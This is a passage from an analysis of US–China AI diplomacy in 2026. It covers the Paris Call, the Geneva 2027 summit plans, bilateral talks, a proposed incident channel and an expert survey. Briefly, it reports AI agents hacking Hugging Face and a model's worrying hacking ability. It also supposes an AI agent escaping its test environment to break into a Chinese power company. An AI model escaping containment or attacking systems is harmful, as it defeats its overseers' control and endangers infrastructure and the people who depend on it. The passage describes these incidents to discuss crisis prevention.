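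The Paris Call shows that few countries will join when promises become more specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Because so few governments signed, China's absence may mean only that France did not seek its signature.

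Whether the US and China have signed a text has depended mostly on its content and on the government in office, and little on the host alone. But the host usually writes the first draft. India wanted a summit about AI's practical impact and drafted a text to match, which made it easier for both countries to sign but gave them little to do about frontier risk.

### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports that the ITU and other UN partners will co-host. In August 2026 the Swiss cabinet chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", set a budget of about six million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims (La Télé's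 *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026)). Sponsors may contribute but are to have no influence.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates at the Global Dialogue, said Switzerland wanted everyone to take part in AI, including developing countries, and closer links between rule-making, science and practical use. His reported remarks include no plan for bringing in the United States and China. Previous hosts got both countries to attend, so Switzerland probably can too, but the rank of the delegations will matter more than attendance alone.

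Rösti also spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired in 2026. He warned about arbitrary surveillance and said AI should be firmly based on human rights. China has never belonged to the coalition, and Trump ordered the United States to leave it in January 2026. Swiss diplomats will have to keep their role in the coalition separate from the summit if they want both powers to trust the draft.

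A more familiar objection to Switzerland's neutrality concerns sanctions. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Swiss government argues that neutrality law forbids military support for a country at war but allows economic sanctions. Russia disagrees, and in August 2022 it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

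China has been less strict than Russia about Swiss neutrality, and Switzerland's sanctions on Russia have hurt its relations with Beijing much less than those with Moscow. Switzerland did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights in Xinjiang, and it has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for AI talks in 2024 and for trade talks in 2025, both well after the sanctions on Russia began.

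It could still affect the AI summit indirectly. China stayed away from the conference on peace in Ukraine that Switzerland hosted in June 2024, saying that both Russia and Ukraine should take part. The Swiss had not invited Russia. They will face a similar choice over the guest list in 2027, and will also have to decide how much to say about the UN in their text. Strong support for the UN's role would please Beijing and the UN co-hosts but make the US less likely to sign.

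## The official talks of 2026 in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments resumed official AI talks a year before the Geneva summit planned for 2027, without a neutral host or outside convener. All their known AI talks of 2026 took place in China or the United States, and they still agreed on more than their officials had in Geneva in 2024.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
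|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Beijing | Trump and Xi | A dialogue, in principle |
| 20 September | New York | Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng | First AI session within the trade talks |
| 23–25 September | Washington | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and the incident channel |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions |

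### Four months between Beijing and New York

Trump's visit to Beijing was the first by an American president since 2017 and followed a tense spring. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists US sanctions on three Chinese satellite-imagery firms, charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent, and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

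AI was a small part of the summit. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. According to Lim and Kok, the presidents discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Ten days later, Fudan University's AI governance centre wrote that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure about the new channels. By September, Kimmel still found few details of the AI dialogue.

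The summit gave the two governments a timetable for further meetings. Xi would visit Washington in the autumn, and the two countries promised to support each other as hosts that year, China of the APEC summit and the United States of the G20. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) forecast four meetings between the presidents in 2026.

The known official contacts in July, a video call and the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, did little to advance talks on AI. On the call, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of trade with the United States, complained to US treasury secretary Bessent about recent American trade curbs.

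He and Bessent met in New York on Sunday 20 September, joined by Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end of a report about trade. Four days later the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The governments had already held an AI dialogue outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024.

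Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had a dialogue and might meet again in two months. He said the United States had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, and had suggested a system for doing so. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the meeting was a success because both sides had committed to another. He expected the talks to become substantive only once the two sides trusted each other more.

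### Dialogue and channel

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York session. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Their officials still had an agreement ready by the end of the visit.

The White House announced in a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September that the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet. Xinhua confirmed these points the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and said the next round would take place in November. The two announcements match much more closely than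 the readouts from Geneva did in 2024.

The two governments' announcements use different names for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably stylistic, since the Trump administration uses its term for the whole technology. It could still cause a dispute over the channel's scope, because the channel covers "SI incidents" in one announcement and "AI-related incidents" in the other. If an ordinary recommendation algorithm caused a crisis, the two sides could disagree about whether the channel applied.

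The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Kratsios accepted the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen and the November round

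In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round of talks as due.

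Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Lawder and Chiacu report. Xinhua's report does not mention a military commitment. The Shenzhen understanding therefore has weaker support for now than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published in the same words.

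It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The September announcements gave a month but no city. Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Lawder and Chiacu's account of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Officials may have met on the sidelines of APEC without announcing it, or by video, as the new US–China Board of Trade did on 13 November. They may have counted the presidents' conversation as the next exchange, or delayed the round. A confirmed session with named participants would be an improvement on 2024, when the Geneva talks had no second round.

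Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Press accounts of the plans focus on trade. The presidents still have to complete tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens when their trade truce ends. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives the end date as 10 January 2027. They could discuss AI in Miami, but the G20 itself is unlikely to produce much on the subject, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

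### Why the talks revived

Leaders' meetings were not enough by themselves, since Trump and Xi had met in Busan in October 2025 and nothing followed on AI. The largest change before their next meeting was the alarm in April 2026 over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Lim and Kok write that such incidents made calls for independent testing and common standards more urgent. The order of events fits this explanation, as the presidents discussed a dialogue soon after the Mythos alarm and the Americans made a specific proposal on incidents after the July hack.

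The incidents also made the danger easier to discuss. In Geneva, Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern. An AI agent that hacks is a practical problem for any country with banks and power grids. A government can want to be warned about one without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

The presidents' timetable, rather than the alarm, set the dates, and each summit needed results to announce. Kimmel warns that both governments may have reasons to talk while doing nothing, such as adding an item to a thin list of results or looking like a responsible power. CSIS thought in May that China also wanted to forestall new American tariffs and export controls, which gave it a further reason to keep meeting. The trade truce therefore helped bring about the AI talks by giving the two governments regular meetings to which they could add AI.

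Venue explains much less. If a neutral host were necessary to overcome Chinese suspicion, China should have been reluctant to discuss AI in New York and Washington, especially since the US kept giving it cause for complaint. Kratsios's memo came out before the Beijing summit. Twelve days before the New York session, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, which China called groundless. The US tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had asked for no new restrictions before the talks, and by that standard the US fell short each time, but the meetings still went ahead.

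The suspicion remained. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem in the AI competition, and expected cooperation only on certain common interests. The 2026 agreements did not require either government to slow its companies, open a laboratory to inspectors or give up a weapon, so the year's talks are weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept limits on AI at a meeting in Washington.

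### AI inside the trade talks

Diplomats and security officials held the 2024 talks in Geneva. In New York, AI was added to an existing series of trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who prepare much of what their presidents sign. They were more senior than the negotiators in Geneva, where Yang Tao, a Foreign Ministry department head, led the Chinese side. Their seniority helped the incident channel move quickly. The Americans proposed it on a Sunday, and the White House announced it the following Friday.

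The trade talks also continue when talks on AI stall. The Commerce Ministry counts the New York meeting as the eighth round. Negotiators return every few months because of tariffs and a truce that expires, but nothing forced the two governments to repeat the Geneva AI dialogue.

The drawback is that a trade dispute can now stop the AI talks too. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) put the AI dialogue in the same headline as the tariff cuts, which cover farm goods, toys and small appliances (the $38 billion is in Singapore dollars). A government that wants better terms on soybeans could threaten to skip the AI session. The truce is not very secure either. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain it.

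Export controls are a more specific problem. Stanciuc reported that the two sides kept them out of the AI discussion in New York, and the Commerce Ministry did not list them among the subjects of that round. But the trade negotiators cannot ignore them for long. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He approved of new limits on renting computing power abroad and urged American laboratories to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His Chinese counterparts call this policy containment, and they have to discuss shared risks with him while he publicly defends it.

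Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel argued that export controls already had a place in the economic channels and should stay there, leaving AI talks free for risks that affect both countries. But the governments put AI into the economic channel as well. They could still keep the subjects apart by giving the AI dialogue its own session and delegation, but the September announcements did not say which agencies would run the dialogue.

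Finance officials also need technical help. Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing models, so he would have to bring people who run such tests. The published accounts of the New York talks name only the economic officials, so it is unclear whether either side brought specialists.

### The same negotiators in third countries

The trade talks offer a useful comparison, because largely the same officials had met in five third countries during 2025.

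| Round | Dates in 2025 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 10–11 May | Joint statement and large tariff cuts |
| London | 9–10 June | Framework for carrying out the Geneva terms, including rare earths |
| Stockholm | 28–29 July | Groundwork for a longer truce |
| Madrid | 14–15 September | Framework on the ownership of TikTok |
| Kuala Lumpur | 25–26 October | Outline of the deal Trump and Xi reached in Busan |

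The Geneva trade talks produced the first joint US–China statement on trade in many years, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), which also named He, Bessent and Greer to lead the later talks. After the Stockholm round, Trump extended the truce until 10 November, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025). These rounds achieved more than the AI talks held in Geneva a year earlier, so the location was hardly the reason the AI talks failed.

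All five sites were in third countries, so neither delegation had to travel to the other's country. In May 2025, with tariffs above 100% on both sides, a trip to Washington could have made He Lifeng look like a petitioner, and Bessent would have had the same problem in Beijing. The hosts did not have to be strictly neutral, since He Lifeng went to Britain, Sweden and Spain, which all belong to NATO.

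By September 2026 that problem had eased. The presidents had agreed to take turns, with meetings in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami, so a Chinese negotiator could travel to New York without appearing to beg. The trip was also convenient because Xi was about to arrive. The Kuala Lumpur round had likewise taken place while Trump was in Malaysia for a regional summit, a few days before he met Xi in South Korea. The ministers seem to have chosen places to fit their presidents' travel plans more than for neutrality. If the ministry counts from Geneva, two more rounds took place between Kuala Lumpur and New York, so the third-country phase cannot be dated exactly from these six meetings.

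This history supports a modest case that third countries contributed indirectly to the AI agreements reached in Washington. Geneva and London gave the negotiators somewhere to start when relations were at their worst, and the truce they worked out there made the visits of 2026 possible. But the tariff war was hurting both countries, and the two governments might have found a way to end it without a third country, by telephone or by meeting in China or the United States.

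Chinese negotiators might raise chips in this channel again because American trade negotiators bargained over technology controls in the 2025 rounds, which American officials had refused to do at the 2024 AI talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls, joined the American team in London, and Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software a few weeks later. China then agreed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers under the deal described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

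### Gaps in the incident channel

The governments have agreed that there should be a channel for serious incidents. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about its own models. Little else is public. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what the notifications would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

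Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese electricity firm. Beijing sees an attack from the United States and must decide whether the American government ordered it. A quick message saying that a company has lost control of an agent, with technical details to help stop it, could prevent retaliation.

For that to work, the company first has to tell Washington, and an official there has to decide the case is serious enough to report to a rival. The official may hesitate, because sending a warning means admitting fault and could reveal what the model can do. The Chinese recipient then has to believe the warning, even though a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. Neither government has published a requirement to send a warning, acknowledge one or answer questions about it.

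A threshold based on national security may also be too high. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did not attack a Chinese ministry, so Washington might have had no reason to use the channel. Yet details of how the agents worked together would have helped Chinese defenders prepare for a similar attack. A broader rule that covers near misses would be more informative, but it would require each side to disclose more about its companies' failures.

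Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS told Lim and Kok that a working system would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. He thought it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. It would help most in the early stages of a crisis, when neither side is sure of the facts or the other's intentions, and would rest on shared vulnerabilities instead of strategic trust. Manoj Harjani of RSIS in Singapore agreed that it was easily achievable, but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively.

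The United States and China have a poor record with crisis hotlines. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. During the 2023 balloon incident, the Chinese military did not take a US call on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing chose not to answer because it was angry about the incident that had made the call necessary.

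An AI channel could avoid part of this problem by carrying written alerts, which one side can send even when the other refuses to talk. Regular test messages would show whether anyone was reading them. But an alert about a runaway model would often need a follow-up conversation, and judging by what happened in 2023, China might refuse one while it was still deciding whom to blame.

### Kimmel's survey

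Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in Track II work on AI safety which AI subjects the governments could usefully discuss. The former officials had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for value (how far cooperation would reduce serious risks) and feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress).

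Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement in 2024. The other was using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the subjects more urgent.

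Four topics ranked highest on value and feasibility combined: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two of them, which would first share information and then move to closer cooperation. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is closely related to the nuclear topic, and the incident channel could help with the others.

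The survey is more useful as a guide to how experienced people think than as a forecast. Kimmel found the respondents through professional connections and, for the Track II group, referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points. The article does not explain how Kimmel turned a five-point scale into percentages. The question about feasibility also reminded respondents of the many ways US–China dialogues fail, which may have lowered the scores. Nobody in the first group had negotiated for Beijing, so the survey is weak evidence of what Chinese officials consider feasible. It included no question about venue.

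A gap between the groups is still plausible, because the former officials had watched official negotiations collapse over spy planes and Taiwan, while the Track II participants had mostly worked in meetings designed to continue through such crises. Kimmel thinks the AI safety community needs to adapt its message to officials with that experience, and that governments need to draw on expertise from laboratories and universities. After the May summit, the US government invited public comments on the Board of Trade, including on which tariffs to change. Kimmel suggests that it do the same for the AI dialogue.
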